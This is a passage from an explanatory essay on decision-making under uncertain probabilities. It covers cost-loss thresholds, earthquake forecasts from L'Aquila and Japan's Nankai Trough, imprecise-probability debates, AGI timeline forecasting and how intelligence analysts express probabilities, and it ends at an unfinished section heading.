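Now suppose the threshold is 30%, so the scheme would prevent a loss of *C* ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3*C*. The average of 37.5% is still high enough to justify it. But if the government learned that the right figure was 15%, it would drop the scheme and accept an expected loss of 15% of 3.3*C*, or 0.5*C*, which is half of *C* less than it would spend by going ahead. If it learned that the right figure was 60%, it would go ahead anyway and save nothing. Each answer is equally likely, so learning who is right is worth a quarter of *C*, or £1 billion for a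 scheme costing £4 billion.

| Action threshold | Advice at 15% | Advice at 60% | Best choice at 37.5% | Value of learning who is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | act | act | act | 0 |
| 30% | don't act | act | act | 0.25*C* |
| 50% | don't act | act | don't act | 0.10*C* |
| 70% | don't act | don't act | don't act | 0 |

A more precise probability is therefore worth having only when the range of credible probabilities crosses the threshold. The forecasters disagree by the same amount in both rows, but their disagreement affects what the government should do only in the second. Before commissioning more forecasts, an official can check whether the lowest and highest credible figures lead to the same decision.

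If the government knew whether mass unemployment was coming, and not just which forecaster was right, it would pay for the scheme only when mass unemployment was coming. It would expect to pay 37.5% of the time, and so save 0.625*C on average, whether the threshold was 10% or 30%. When the threshold is 10%, all of that saving comes from removing the uncertainty that both forecasters share, because their disagreement costs nothing.

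### Lead time and waiting

Most policies take time to set up. A measure that takes *k* years helps only if the event comes later than that, so the probability to compare with the threshold is the chance that the event comes after year *k* and while the measure is still useful. On Kokotajlo's figures from early 2026, a measure ready by January 2029 had a 72% chance of being in time for AI that matches top experts, and one ready in January 2033 had a 37% chance.

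A forecast of earlier arrival can weaken the case for a slow measure. Someone who is sure that such AI will arrive within two years has little reason to begin a ten-year programme to prepare for it. Someone who spreads their probability over many years may have good reason to begin both the programme and some quick precautions, because the precautions could help if the AI arrives before the programme is finished, and the programme could help if it arrives later.

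Whether to wait for better evidence depends on how soon the evidence will arrive and how soon the harm could occur. Suppose that in the invented scheme, with its 30% threshold, each forecaster spreads the risk evenly over the five years. If waiting one year would show who is right, the information is worth 0.25*C*, as before. But if the right figure is 60%, there is a 12% chance that mass unemployment arrives during that year, before the scheme exists. The government would then suffer a preventable loss of 3.3*C* but would have saved the *C* it never spent, for a net loss of 2.3*C*. The expected cost of this risk is about 0.28*C* if the higher forecast is right, or 0.14*C* on average over the two forecasts. Waiting therefore leaves the government better off by about 0.11*C*. If the evidence takes two years to arrive, the average cost doubles to 0.28*C*, which is more than the information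 is worth, so the government does slightly better by acting at once.

Waiting loses much more when a scheme takes years to build. Suppose the scheme with the 10% threshold takes three years and the government counts only the five-year window. The scheme can help only in the fourth and fifth years, for which the two forecasters give probabilities of 6% and 24%. The average is 15%, which is above the threshold, so the government should start now, for an expected net gain of half of *C*. If it waits a year to learn who is right, the scheme can help only in the fifth year and is worth building only if the higher forecast is right. The expected gain falls to 0.16*C*. If the government waits two years, the scheme will be ready only as the window closes, too late to help even if the government knows by then which forecaster is right.

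A real scheme would still be useful after five years, so a full calculation would cover its whole life. Lead time can also create disagreement. The forecasters agreed about the scheme when it had no lead time, but one of them now gives a probability below 10%. The government could shorten the lead time by drafting the law and testing the payment system, and it could do both cheaply before deciding whether to build the rest.

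Waiting often makes sense with storms, because forecasts usually improve each day as the storm approaches. Expensive action is also easier to justify. Douglas and Azarbakht (2020), in *Cost–benefit analyses to assess the potential of Operational Earthquake Forecasting*, point out that after a forecast of a flood or hurricane, the event is likely enough to make evacuation worthwhile. The chance of a damaging earthquake stays small even during a swarm, so only cheap precautions tend to be worthwhile. Officials may also learn little by waiting another day during a swarm.

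### Was evacuating L'Aquila warranted?

Marzocchi and Woo (2009) proposed combining eruption forecasts with costs and benefits to decide when to evacuate the area around Vesuvius. Van Stiphout, Wiemer and Marzocchi (2010) applied the same approach to the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, asking whether the swarm of smaller earthquakes before it had justified evacuating people from vulnerable buildings. They concluded that it had not, because the probability of a large earthquake was still too low.

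In *Short-term probabilistic earthquake risk assessment considering time-dependent b values* (2016), Gulia, Tormann and colleagues repeated the analysis with different models and reached the opposite conclusion for the weakest buildings, those made of adobe, mud or dry stone. They valued a life at $1 million and considered evacuations costing $20, $50 or $500 per person per day. Under the cost-loss rule, evacuating someone for $50 a day is worthwhile if their chance of dying that day is above 50 ÷ 1,000,000, or 1 in 20,000.

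That threshold applies to one person's death, so the probability of an earthquake has to be multiplied by the chance that it kills someone in that building. Gulia and colleagues estimated how likely an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 or more was on the last day before the main shock. Two versions of ETAS gave 0.005% and 0.01%. At 0.01%, evacuation would be justified only for someone with at least a 50% chance of being killed if the earthquake came. Their own model gave 0.45%, which would justify evacuating anyone with just over a 1% chance of being killed. With this model, the risk crossed the $50 threshold three days before the earthquake.

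The difference arises because ETAS uses a fixed mix of magnitudes, while Gulia and colleagues re-estimated the mix from the latest 100 earthquakes. In the last week of the swarm, the proportion of larger shocks rose well above its usual level, and extending that pattern to magnitude 6.3 gave a probability about 50 times higher.

In this real case, credible models fell on opposite sides of a threshold, so better information would have been valuable. But the evidence for the higher figure is weak. Gulia and colleagues studied a single swarm that they knew had ended in disaster, and the same kind of hindsight made many earlier precursors look convincing. They said researchers must test the model on many other swarms, including those that did not end in disaster, and then on future ones. Even their figure implied a more than 99% chance that no such earthquake would happen that day.

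Evacuation was also the most expensive option. Douglas and Azarbakht list cheaper ones that Gordon Woo had proposed for northern Italy in June 2012, after damaging earthquakes the month before. Restocking emergency supplies would cost €1,000 and might save €500,000, so it is worthwhile if the chance of damaging shaking is above 0.2%. Sending more soldiers and firefighters has a threshold of 0.5%. Removing the stocks from a petrochemical plant costs 20 times as much as restocking supplies, but its threshold is only 0.1% because it might prevent a loss of €20 million. For a family in L'Aquila, a night outdoors was a small enough inconvenience that even a small chance of a large earthquake could justify it.

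People are bad at judging on the spot whether a probability is high enough to justify action. *Public understanding and scientific uncertainty* (Demichelis and Ongaro, 2024) reviews research suggesting that people overweight small probabilities but ignore them completely once they seem small enough. This is a good reason to set thresholds beforehand, as Marzocchi urged after the earthquake in *Long- and short-term operational earthquake forecasting in Italy* (2010).

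### Japan's advisories

Since December 2022, Japan has had a system of this kind for its northern Pacific coast, which warns that one large earthquake may be followed by a much larger one. Japan issued the first of these advisories on 8 December 2025, after a magnitude 7.5 earthquake, and the second on 20 April 2026, after a magnitude 7.7. It had used a separate system for the Nankai Trough, further south, in August 2024.

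In April, Japan's government put the chance of a megaquake within about a week at 1%, compared with 0.1% in normal times, according to the Associated Press' *Earthquake sets off brief tsunami alert and a megaquake advisory* (2026). A Cabinet Office official quoted in News On Japan's *Japan Gov't Warns of Possible Megaquake* defined a megaquake as an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more. The government's advisory covered 182 municipalities from Hokkaido to Chiba, near Tokyo. Officials stressed that it was not a prediction. They asked people to carry on with their daily lives but to check their shelters and evacuation routes. *Earthquake Advisory* (2026) reports that they also asked people to keep cash, identity papers and medicines with them at all times.

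The cost-loss rule helps to explain this mild response. If a precaution is worthwhile at 0.1% a week, people should already be taking it, and storing emergency food and water is probably one example. Evacuating 182 municipalities for a week would be so expensive that its threshold is very probably above 1%, so the advisory doesn't justify it. The advisory should change decisions only about precautions with thresholds between 0.1% and 1%. Carrying medicines everywhere is a plausible example, since it is too much trouble to do all year but easy enough for a week. In practice the advisory also reminds people to take precautions they should have taken long before.

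No megaquake followed the December advisory. If the 1% figure is right, 99 out of 100 such advisories should end this way, so the advisory was not a mistake. The outcome doesn't confirm the figure either, since the usual 0.1% would have led to the same result 999 times out of 1,000. Japan would need to issue hundreds of advisories before anyone could tell from its record whether the right number was 1% or 0.1%. Long before then, residents may decide that the warnings mean nothing. The government can limit that risk by asking for little each time, because people are more likely to keep taking a precaution that takes almost no effort.

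## When the probability itself is a range

A government needs a single probability to compare with an action threshold, and since September 2025 Japan has no longer had one for a major Nankai Trough earthquake. The government's Earthquake Research Committee had put the chance of a magnitude 8 to 9 earthquake there within 30 years at "about 80%". It replaced that estimate with two ranges, "60 to 90% or higher" and "20 to 50%". The committee had never before published two probabilities for one earthquake, according to *Nankai Trough megaquake* (2025), an article from the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST).

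### Two models of one fault

Both figures come from models in which strain builds up until the fault slips, with random disturbances that make the timing irregular. The models differ in how they treat the size of past earthquakes.

The lower figure comes from a model that uses only dates and assumes every great earthquake releases the same amount of strain. The committee fitted it to the six earthquakes since 1361, which came 117 years apart on average. By January 2025, 79 years had passed since the last one. Japan uses this model for its other offshore faults.

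In the model behind the higher figure, a larger earthquake releases more strain, so the fault takes longer to reload. The model builds on work by Yosihiko Ogata, who also introduced ETAS (STAR-E Project, 2025). The committee measures an earthquake's size by how far it lifted the harbour at Murotsu, in the city of Muroto. Records of this uplift exist for only three earthquakes. The committee's full report (地震調査委員会, *南海トラフの地震活動の長期評価（第二版一部改訂）について*, 2025) gives 1.83 m in 1707, 1.13 m in 1854 and 1.02 m in 1946. The wait was 147 years after the first earthquake and 91 years after the second. If the wait were simply proportional to the uplift, the next earthquake would come 82 years after 1946, in about 2028. The committee's own calculation allows for measurement errors and gives an average wait of 96 years.

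Those errors are large, about half a metre either way for the two older earthquakes. Hashimoto, Ozawa and Kano (2023), in *Reexamination of Uplift at the Murotsu Port based on the Kubono Documents*, checked the family papers that record the harbour's depths. They found that the 1707 figures were copied from other documents, that the date of the measurement before the earthquake is unknown, and that thousands of labourers had worked on the harbour every year since it opened in 1679. The committee adds that the depth after the earthquake was measured about 50 years later, and that the officials may have used either of two measuring rods. Its four interpretations of the 1707 evidence give uplifts from 1.45 m to 2.25 m. The model also implies that the harbour sinks by about 11 mm a year between earthquakes, but modern surveys show only 5 to 7 mm.

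Hashimoto had already argued, in *Is the Long-Term Probability of the Occurrence of Large Earthquakes* (2022), that the committee should treat the trough like every other fault. In 2013 the committee had calculated a probability of 10 to 30% from earthquake dates alone, but it left this figure in the explanatory notes and updated only the higher one each year. It moved the lower figure into the main text after experts objected and the matter came up in parliament, according to a summary by its parent body, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion (地震調査研究推進本部, 2025).

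The committee would not choose between the models because a proper test would require far more earthquakes than the records contain. It did advise officials on what to tell the public. They should say that the danger is in the highest of three ranks, which begins at 26%, and if they need a number they should emphasise the higher one, on the principle of "act when in doubt". (The bottom of the lower range is 20%, so strictly the top rank covers most of that range and not all of it.)

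Tokyo Weekender (2025) reported that the mayor of Shizuoka called the two figures "extremely confusing" and that the mayor of Tokoname feared the wider spread would make residents less careful. An official in Kochi expected to concentrate on the higher figure. The outlet also wrote of public confusion, but it quoted only officials. Naoshi Hirata, the committee's chairman, told reporters that the earthquake might be more than 30 years away or might come within a year, according to The Japan Times (2025).

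### Yearly rates

If the hazard rate were constant, a 30-year probability *P* would correspond to a yearly chance of 1 − (1 − P)^(1/30). The old figure of 80% becomes 5.2% a year, the lower range becomes 0.7 to 2.3%, and the higher range becomes 3.0 to 7.4% or more. The yearly chance is therefore ten times as high at 90% as at 20%, which is easy to miss when comparing the 30-year probabilities.

These rates are only illustrative because the hazard in both models rises as strain builds up. The committee's figures for other periods show how much this matters.

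| Period from January 2025 | Dates only | Dates and uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.07 to 9% | almost 0 to 40% |
| 20 years | 6 to 30% | 20 to 80% |
| 30 years | 20 to 50% | 60 to 90% or higher |
| 40 years | 40 to 70% | 80 to 90% or higher |
| 50 years | 60 to 90% | about 90% or higher |

Constant yearly rates that give a probability of 20 to 50% over 30 years would give 7 to 21% over the first ten, but the dates-only model gives 0.07 to 9%. Someone who used the yearly rates above to plan for the next decade would overestimate the danger.

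The committee also reports that a constant rate for the three earthquakes used in the higher model would give a probability of about 20% over 30 years, compared with an average of about 70% from the model itself. Most of the higher figure therefore depends on the assumption that these earthquakes follow a cycle, and a similar assumption failed at Parkfield. The choice of model also matters most over 30 years, the period Japan publishes, since the two ranges overlap at 10, 20 and 50 years but not at 30 or 40.

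### Sets of probabilities

For each model, the committee ran 100,000 calculations with different plausible inputs, and each published range covers 70% of the results. An official who wants one number from a single model can take the average of its results. The committee gave the models no weights, so the official can't average across them in the same way. JST therefore warned readers not to merge the two ranges into "20 to 90%".

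This second kind of disagreement is imprecise probability in the strict sense. Formally, a person's belief is a set of probability functions, each of which assigns every event a probability and obeys the usual rules. The range for an event runs from the lowest probability that any function assigns it to the highest. The set contains more information than the ranges do. For example, every function here assigns a higher probability to an earthquake within 40 years than to one within 30, so a person can be sure that the first is more likely without having a single probability for either.

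The best-known reason to think that people hold such beliefs comes from Daniel Ellsberg, who described two urns in 1961. One contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones. The other contains 100 balls, all red or black, in an unknown mix. Many people prefer to draw from the first urn when offered a prize for drawing red, and also when offered the same prize for drawing black. No single probability fits both choices, because they imply that red and black each have a chance below 50% in the unknown urn, but the two chances must add up to 100%. A set of probabilities does fit, because if the chance of red could be anything from 0 to 100%, a cautious person would avoid the unknown urn whichever colour wins.

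Critics argue that preferring the known urn is a mistake, because someone who tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on has exactly a 50% chance of winning from the unknown urn, whatever the mix. But the coin helps only people who can choose their colour, and a city on the Nankai coast can't choose whether an earthquake would harm or benefit it.

### Four ways to decide

Suppose a coastal city expects to lose ¥250 billion if the earthquake comes within 30 years. A modest programme of sea walls and evacuation towers would cost ¥51 billion and prevent ¥100 billion of the loss. A full programme would cost ¥109 billion and prevent ¥200 billion. These costs are invented, and are high enough that the choice of model matters. Ignoring construction time and interest, the expected net gain over doing nothing, in billions of yen, is as follows.

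| Probability of the earthquake | Modest programme | Full programme | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −31 | −69 | nothing |
| 50% | −1 | −9 | nothing |
| 55% | +4 | +1 | modest |
| 60% | +9 | +11 | full |
| 90% | +39 | +71 | full |

The modest programme is best only when the probability is between 51% and 58%, in the gap between the committee's two ranges. For simplicity, we assume the city's set consists of all probabilities from 20% to 50% and from 60% to 90%.

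One rule, often called maximin, is to choose the option with the best worst-case expectation. For all three options the worst case is a 90% chance of an earthquake. The expected total cost is then ¥225 billion with no programme, ¥186 billion with the modest one and ¥154 billion with the full one, so under this rule the city should build the full programme. When a precaution only reduces the damage, maximin amounts to using the highest credible probability, much as the committee advised. Its weakness is that the other probabilities in the set have no effect on the choice, which would be the same if the dates-only model had given 1%.

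E-admissibility is more permissive. It allows any option that is best according to at least one probability in the set. The city may do nothing or build the full programme, but not the modest one, because no probability in the set makes the modest programme best. The rule doesn't help the city choose between the two remaining options.

Maximality rules out an option only if a single other option beats it at every probability in the set. Doing nothing beats the modest programme at 20% but not at 90%, and the full programme beats it at 90% but not at 20%. Neither beats it at every probability, so the modest programme is permissible. The other two options are also permissible, so the rule doesn't help the city choose.

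Finally, the city could average the models. If it trusts them equally and uses 70% for one and 35% (the middle of the dates-only range) for the other, the average is 52.5%. The modest programme then has an expected net gain of ¥1.5 billion and the full one an expected loss of ¥4 billion, so the city should build the modest one. Averaging therefore selects the option that E-admissibility rules out. The modest programme is a hedge between the two models, and such a hedge is often sensible even when it is not the best option under either. But the result depends on the weights, and with slightly less trust in the uplift data, the city would build nothing.

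The example also shows why JST's warning matters. If the city merged the ranges into a single range of 20 to 90%, its set of probabilities would include 55%, and the modest programme would become E-admissible.

### Elga's two bets

The philosopher Adam Elga argued in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010) that a rational person can't have imprecise probabilities. His argument uses two bets on a claim for which there is little evidence. The first bet loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. The second wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. A person who cares only about the money knows that she will be offered both bets, one right after the other, and she learns nothing about the claim in between.

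The first premise is that she would be irrational to refuse both bets. Taking both earns $5 whatever happens, and refusing both earns nothing.

The second premise is that anyone who defends imprecise probabilities must explain why someone who holds them may not refuse both bets. A person with a single probability never refuses both, because she gains on average from the first if her probability is below 60% and from the second if it is above 40%, and at least one of these is always true. Suppose instead that her probabilities run from 10% to 80%. At 80% the first bet loses $5 on average, and at 10% the second loses $7.50. E-admissibility and maximality both allow her to turn down each bet when it is offered, and therefore to turn down both.

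The third premise is that no good rule for imprecise probabilities can forbid her from refusing both bets. A rule might require her to take the second bet because she refused the first. But refusing the first bet cost her nothing, so she is now in the same position as a stranger who is offered only the second bet, and the stranger may refuse. Elga thinks a past offer that no longer affects her money shouldn't change what she ought to do. A rule might instead make her pick one probability from her range and use it for every bet, but then the range no longer affects her choices. Elga concludes that rational probabilities are single numbers.

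The third premise is the weakest. A person who follows the worst-case rule and thinks ahead will take both bets, without any appeal to past offers. She can see that if she refuses the first, she will refuse the second too and end up with nothing. If she takes the first, adding the second replaces a worst-case expected loss of $5 with a certain gain of $5, so she will take it.

Another reply is that she should judge whole plans. Taking both bets beats refusing both at every probability in her set, so even maximality rules out the plan of refusing both. Elga's comparison with the stranger is a real difficulty for this reply, because its defenders have to explain why she should keep to a plan once part of it is over. But people often treat their own plans as binding, and a government can make its plans binding by law.

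One can also reject the first premise. In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp* (2014), Jake Chandler argued that Elga had not justified such a strong requirement, and that at least one kind of imprecise theory satisfies a slightly weaker one. Missing a certain $5 gain is also less serious than accepting a certain loss. Elga's argument seems to succeed against permissive decision rules applied to one choice at a time, but it doesn't show that imprecise beliefs are themselves irrational.

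### When learning widens the range

The worst-case rule handles Elga's bets but has trouble with dilation, in which a range widens whatever the new evidence turns out to be.

Suppose two theories both give a 30% chance that AGI will arrive within some period. A new AI system is about to take a test, and high and low scores are equally likely under both theories. According to one theory, the test measures general ability, so a high score would raise the chance of AGI to 50% and a low score would reduce it to 10%. According to the other, companies get high scores by training for the test at the expense of more general research, so a high score would reduce the chance to 20% and a low score would raise it to 40%. The probability is therefore exactly 30% before the test, but becomes a range of 20 to 50% after a high score or 10 to 40% after a low score.

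Suppose there is also a precaution with a threshold of 35%. Before the test, it isn't worth buying under either theory. After the test, the highest credible probability is 50% or 40%, depending on the result, so an official who uses that figure will buy the precaution either way. The official can foresee this and might even pay to cancel the test. Free information never makes the expected result worse for someone with a single probability, so many philosophers see dilation as a serious objection to imprecise probabilities.

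Widening the range is defensible. Nobody knew beforehand what a high score would mean, but this didn't affect the forecast until there was a score to interpret. The bad decision comes from applying the worst-case rule again after the result. If the official compares complete plans before the test, the worst-case rule favours never buying the precaution, which is the choice both theories supported at the start. As with Elga's bets, imprecise probabilities cause less trouble for people who can commit in advance.

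### Imprecise beliefs about AI timelines

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher who has written in defence of imprecise probabilities, thinks that forecasts of AGI should be imprecise. He argues that models of AI progress depend on inputs that the modeller estimates by intuition, and that an intuition is only as reliable as the process that produced it. Forecasters of AGI get very little of the feedback that weather forecasters get every day, the event has no close precedent, and well-informed people go on disagreeing about it for years. Good forecasting records in other fields show that people can be accurate to a certain degree on certain questions, but DiGiovanni doesn't think they show that the same precision is possible for AGI.

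He recommends using a range for an input's median when the modeller can find no reason to prefer one value over another, or has reasons on both sides and can't tell which are stronger. A modeller who hesitates between 40 and 50 for either reason should include both numbers and everything between them in the forecast. This range expresses uncertainty about the median itself, not the spread of possible values around it.

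He also doesn't think all estimates are equally reasonable. Asked to choose between 2030 and 2060 as a median for AGI, he trusts his impression that AI is advancing too fast for 2060 to be reasonable. Imprecision should increase gradually as the evidence gets weaker, and many comparisons will still be possible.

In an online exchange, one critic objected that DiGiovanni was in effect arguing against having medians for any unprecedented event, although forecasters have done reasonably well on questions with less and less precedent. An author of the *AI 2027* timelines forecast accepted that nobody can specify the inputs precisely, but thought such models were still worthwhile because they lay out the reasoning and give people a framework for thinking about the question. DiGiovanni agreed about the framework, but worried that publishing a precise distribution would mislead readers if the forecasters'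 actual beliefs were imprecise.

Another objection is that the range reduces to a single probability as soon as somebody has to act. Suppose an official refuses a precaution that costs £20 million and would prevent a £100 million loss from early AGI, but buys another that costs £40 million and would prevent an equal loss. Swapping them would save £20 million whatever the probability of early AGI. To avoid such mistakes, the official has to choose as if there were one probability, buying precautions whose threshold (cost divided by the loss prevented) is below it and refusing those whose threshold is above it.

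This is a good argument for consistent decisions, but it doesn't show that the evidence supports the number the official uses. An official can adopt 30% for planning, apply it to every precaution, and still tell the public that credible figures run from 10 to 60%. Elga would object that the range then serves no purpose. It doesn't affect the choice once the official has adopted 30%, but other people can use it to see how much depended on adopting 30% and which choices a reasonable successor might reverse.

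### What the dispute changes

The dispute matters only for precautions whose thresholds fall inside the range of credible probabilities. In the earlier example, the three forecasts for the automation of remote work were 10%, 30% and 60%, which average 33%. If a precaution is justified above a threshold of 40%, averaging rejects it, the worst-case rule requires it, and the other two rules allow either decision. An adviser who reports only the average has already chosen to give the forecasters equal weight, and the minister may never learn that this was a choice. Reporting only the range leaves that choice to the minister, who may be no better able to make it than the mayors in Japan were. The adviser can avoid both problems by reporting the average, the range and the thresholds at which the decision would change. Including the average also makes the forecast easier to check later, because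 a range is hard to score.

The L'Aquila commission wanted scientists to supply probabilities and leave the decision to the authorities. Japan's committee published both figures, in line with this advice, but departed from it by telling officials which one to emphasise. Choosing the higher number because it is safer is a judgement about consequences. That choice is easy to defend for stored water and evacuation drills, which do little harm if the earthquake is late, but harder to defend for a precaution such as a long halt to AI development, where a false alarm could itself do great harm. The committee did state its reason openly, though, and any mayor who disagrees can still use the lower figure.

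## What precise probabilities add in international relations

Intelligence analysts asked whether a war is coming can answer with a number, a range or a phrase, and they have usually chosen a phrase. Critics say that phrases waste information and hide disagreement, while many analysts say that nobody understands world politics well enough to justify numerical probabilities. Researchers have been able to test both claims because political forecasts can be checked against outcomes far more often than forecasts of great earthquakes or AGI.

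### "A serious possibility"

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies circulated an estimate that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellite states that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, what odds they had in mind. As Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), he answered that he personally put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The other man was surprised, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

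When Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording, their figures ranged from about 20% to about 80%. They had worked on the sentence together and agreed on it without noticing that they disagreed about the probability it described. Analysts still disagreed about the phrase in a later CIA survey. Their most common reading of "serious possibility" was 60%, but only 49% of them gave a figure within ten percentage points of that.

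*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes a misunderstanding before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but they wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who drafted the report thought readers would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable.

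Kent's remedy was a code that gave each phrase a number. His first version had 11 phrases, but he dropped it because it drew finer distinctions than the evidence could justify. The second had five, running from "almost certain" (93%, give or take 6 points) through "chances about even" to "almost certainly not" (7%, give or take 5). He reserved the bare word "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, so he too allowed for cases where no single probability seemed right.

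Some of Kent's colleagues objected that the code gave language a bogus precision. Kent disparagingly called them "poets", but he conceded that they had one good argument, that many readers are poets too and will miss distinctions that a careful writer has struggled to make. He gave up on printing the code in every estimate.

### Likelihood and confidence

US intelligence agencies now have a standard vocabulary for probabilities, much like Kent's. *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies, gives analysts seven phrases for how likely something is, each with a synonym.

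| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

The scale starts at 1%, which is a serious limitation for rare disasters. Restocking emergency supplies in northern Italy was worthwhile at a probability of 0.2%, and Japan's advisories are based on a rise from 0.1% to 1%. An analyst who uses only the seven phrases can't express such differences.

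The rules also separate likelihood, which is the probability of the event, from confidence, which is how good a basis the analyst has for estimating that probability. For example, most people would be very confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. To prevent confusion, ODNI forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

Analysts still mix up probability and confidence. In January 2017, US agencies reported that President Putin had interfered in the 2016 election to help Donald Trump. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" in this judgement, and the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". Friedman and colleagues point out that the report's key judgements used none of the seven standard phrases for probability, although its appendix listed them. Readers therefore couldn't tell whether the National Security Agency thought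 the claim was less likely to be true than the other two agencies did, or thought it equally likely but on weaker evidence.

Numbers can cause the same confusion. In spring 2011, US officials were debating whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) collects the estimates that President Obama reportedly heard. The leader of the CIA team hunting bin Laden said 95%, and Michael Morell, a senior CIA official, said 60%. Most people said about 80%, and a "Red Team" told to doubt the evidence said 30 or 40%. Obama complained that this gave him "not more certainty but more confusion". According to the paper, he settled on odds of about 50/50.

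Friedman and Zeckhauser think the president should have averaged the estimates. If 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% are equally credible, the average is 69%. They would also have given the Red Team's 40% less weight, since its job was to argue one side, and they suspect that the team leader may have given a high figure to push the president into acting. Leaving out both extremes gives 70%, which is almost the same. Friedman and Zeckhauser go further and claim that every range implies a single number when a choice has to be made now. Defenders of imprecise probabilities would dispute that, but their strongest cases are those in which nobody can say how much weight each estimate deserves, and people in the Abbottabad debate could say quite a lot about that.

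Averaging also requires that the advisers have seen the same evidence, as Morell said they had. Friedman and Zeckhauser describe two analysts who both start from a 5% chance that a country will attack its neighbour this year. One learns that the country is secretly importing arms and moves to 30%. The other learns of unannounced air force exercises and moves to 40%. The average is 35%, but someone who knew both facts should give a higher probability than either analyst. The first fact multiplied the odds of an attack by about 8 and the second by about 13. If the two facts are independent evidence, together they multiply the odds by about 100, from 19 to 1 against to better than 5 to 1 in favour, or 84%. In practice arms imports and exercises often go together, so the right figure would be lower, though still well above 35%.

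In *The Point Of Probabilities*, the British economist John Kay denies that Obama was estimating a probability of 50%. He thinks Obama was accepting that he had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there. Obama did say afterwards that the advisers had offered him "probabilities that disguised uncertainty". Kay may well be right, but sending soldiers still implies a view that bin Laden was likely enough to be there to justify the danger. If Obama ordered the raid believing the probability was 50%, we should expect that he would also have ordered it at 69%. The spread of figures would have mattered only if his action threshold lay inside it.

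A better account of the analysts' confidence may have helped Obama more. Friedman and Zeckhauser propose that analysts report how far their estimate might move if the decision-maker waited, which they call its responsiveness. Suppose the estimate is 70% today. In one of their scenarios, analysts have exhausted their sources, and a month from now the figure is equally likely to be 60%, 70% or 80%. In another, there is a 15% chance of proof that bin Laden isn't there, a 35% chance of proof that he is, and a 50% chance of learning nothing. Analysts could report "medium confidence" in either scenario, but the value of waiting differs. If the raid is worthwhile above 55%, waiting gains nothing in the first scenario, because even an estimate of 60% would justify the raid. In the second, waiting has a 15% chance of preventing a pointless raid, and the decision-maker would have to weigh that against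 the risk that bin Laden notices he is being watched.

The possible future estimates must average 70% in both scenarios, because an analyst who expects to raise the figure next month should raise it now. Likewise, someone who expects to shorten their AI timeline later should shorten it now.

### The forecasters' records

Whether numbers deserve this attention depends on how good the forecasters are. The psychologist Philip Tetlock published the first large study of forecasters' accuracy, *Expert Political Judgment*, in 2005. He had asked specialists for the probabilities of events one, three or five years ahead, both inside and outside their own fields. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) summarises the results. Experts struggled to beat either people from other fields or forecasts extrapolated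 from how often leaders and policies had changed in the past. Reviewers often reported that the experts had done no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, which Tetlock says the study did not show.

The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock helped to run, had more encouraging results. It recruited volunteers for forecasting tournaments that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. They answered questions that officials might ask, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a given date. The organisers randomly assigned some volunteers to an hour of training in probability, and some to teams. At the end of each year they named the top 2% "superforecasters". These people mostly stayed ahead the next year, which would be unlikely if they had merely been lucky.

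Friedman and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Untrained people working alone averaged 0.189, trained people in teams 0.136 and superforecasters 0.093. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), an earlier analysis of two years of the tournament, linked accuracy to cognitive ability, political knowledge, open-mindedness, training and teamwork. The project won the tournament by pooling its forecasts, giving more weight to people with good records, and then pushing the result closer to 0 or 100%. That last step makes sense when each person has evidence the others lack, as in the example of the two analysts.

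There is also some evidence from intelligence analysts, rather than tournament volunteers. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, studied 1,514 forecasts from the reports of a Canadian intelligence unit between 2005 and 2011. The unit attached a number to most of its forecasts, such as 1/10 for the claim that either of two countries would decide to launch a war within six months. The analysts put the event on the correct side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best experts in Tetlock's 2005 study.

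This gap is surprisingly large. The analysts couldn't have earned their score by always predicting that nothing would happen, because Mandel and Barnes's figures imply that roughly 60% of the events did happen. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up on 3,622 forecasts, also found no support for the idea that easy topics explained the analysts' skill. But the analysts forecast no more than about a year ahead, compared with up to five years for Tetlock's experts, and they were writing about matters they followed for a living. About a fifth of the numerical forecasts were also too vague for anyone to say clearly whether they had come true. Mandel and Barnes left those out of the main results, though the score stayed good when they included them with partial marks.

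The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, meaning their probabilities were too close to 50%. Mandel and Barnes found that reading a 75% as 90%, a 25% as 10%, and so on would have reduced the typical gap between stated probability and actual frequency from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. They derived this correction from the same forecasts they tested it on, so it might work less well on new ones. A minister can make this kind of correction only if the agency has recorded numerical probabilities.

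### What rounding costs

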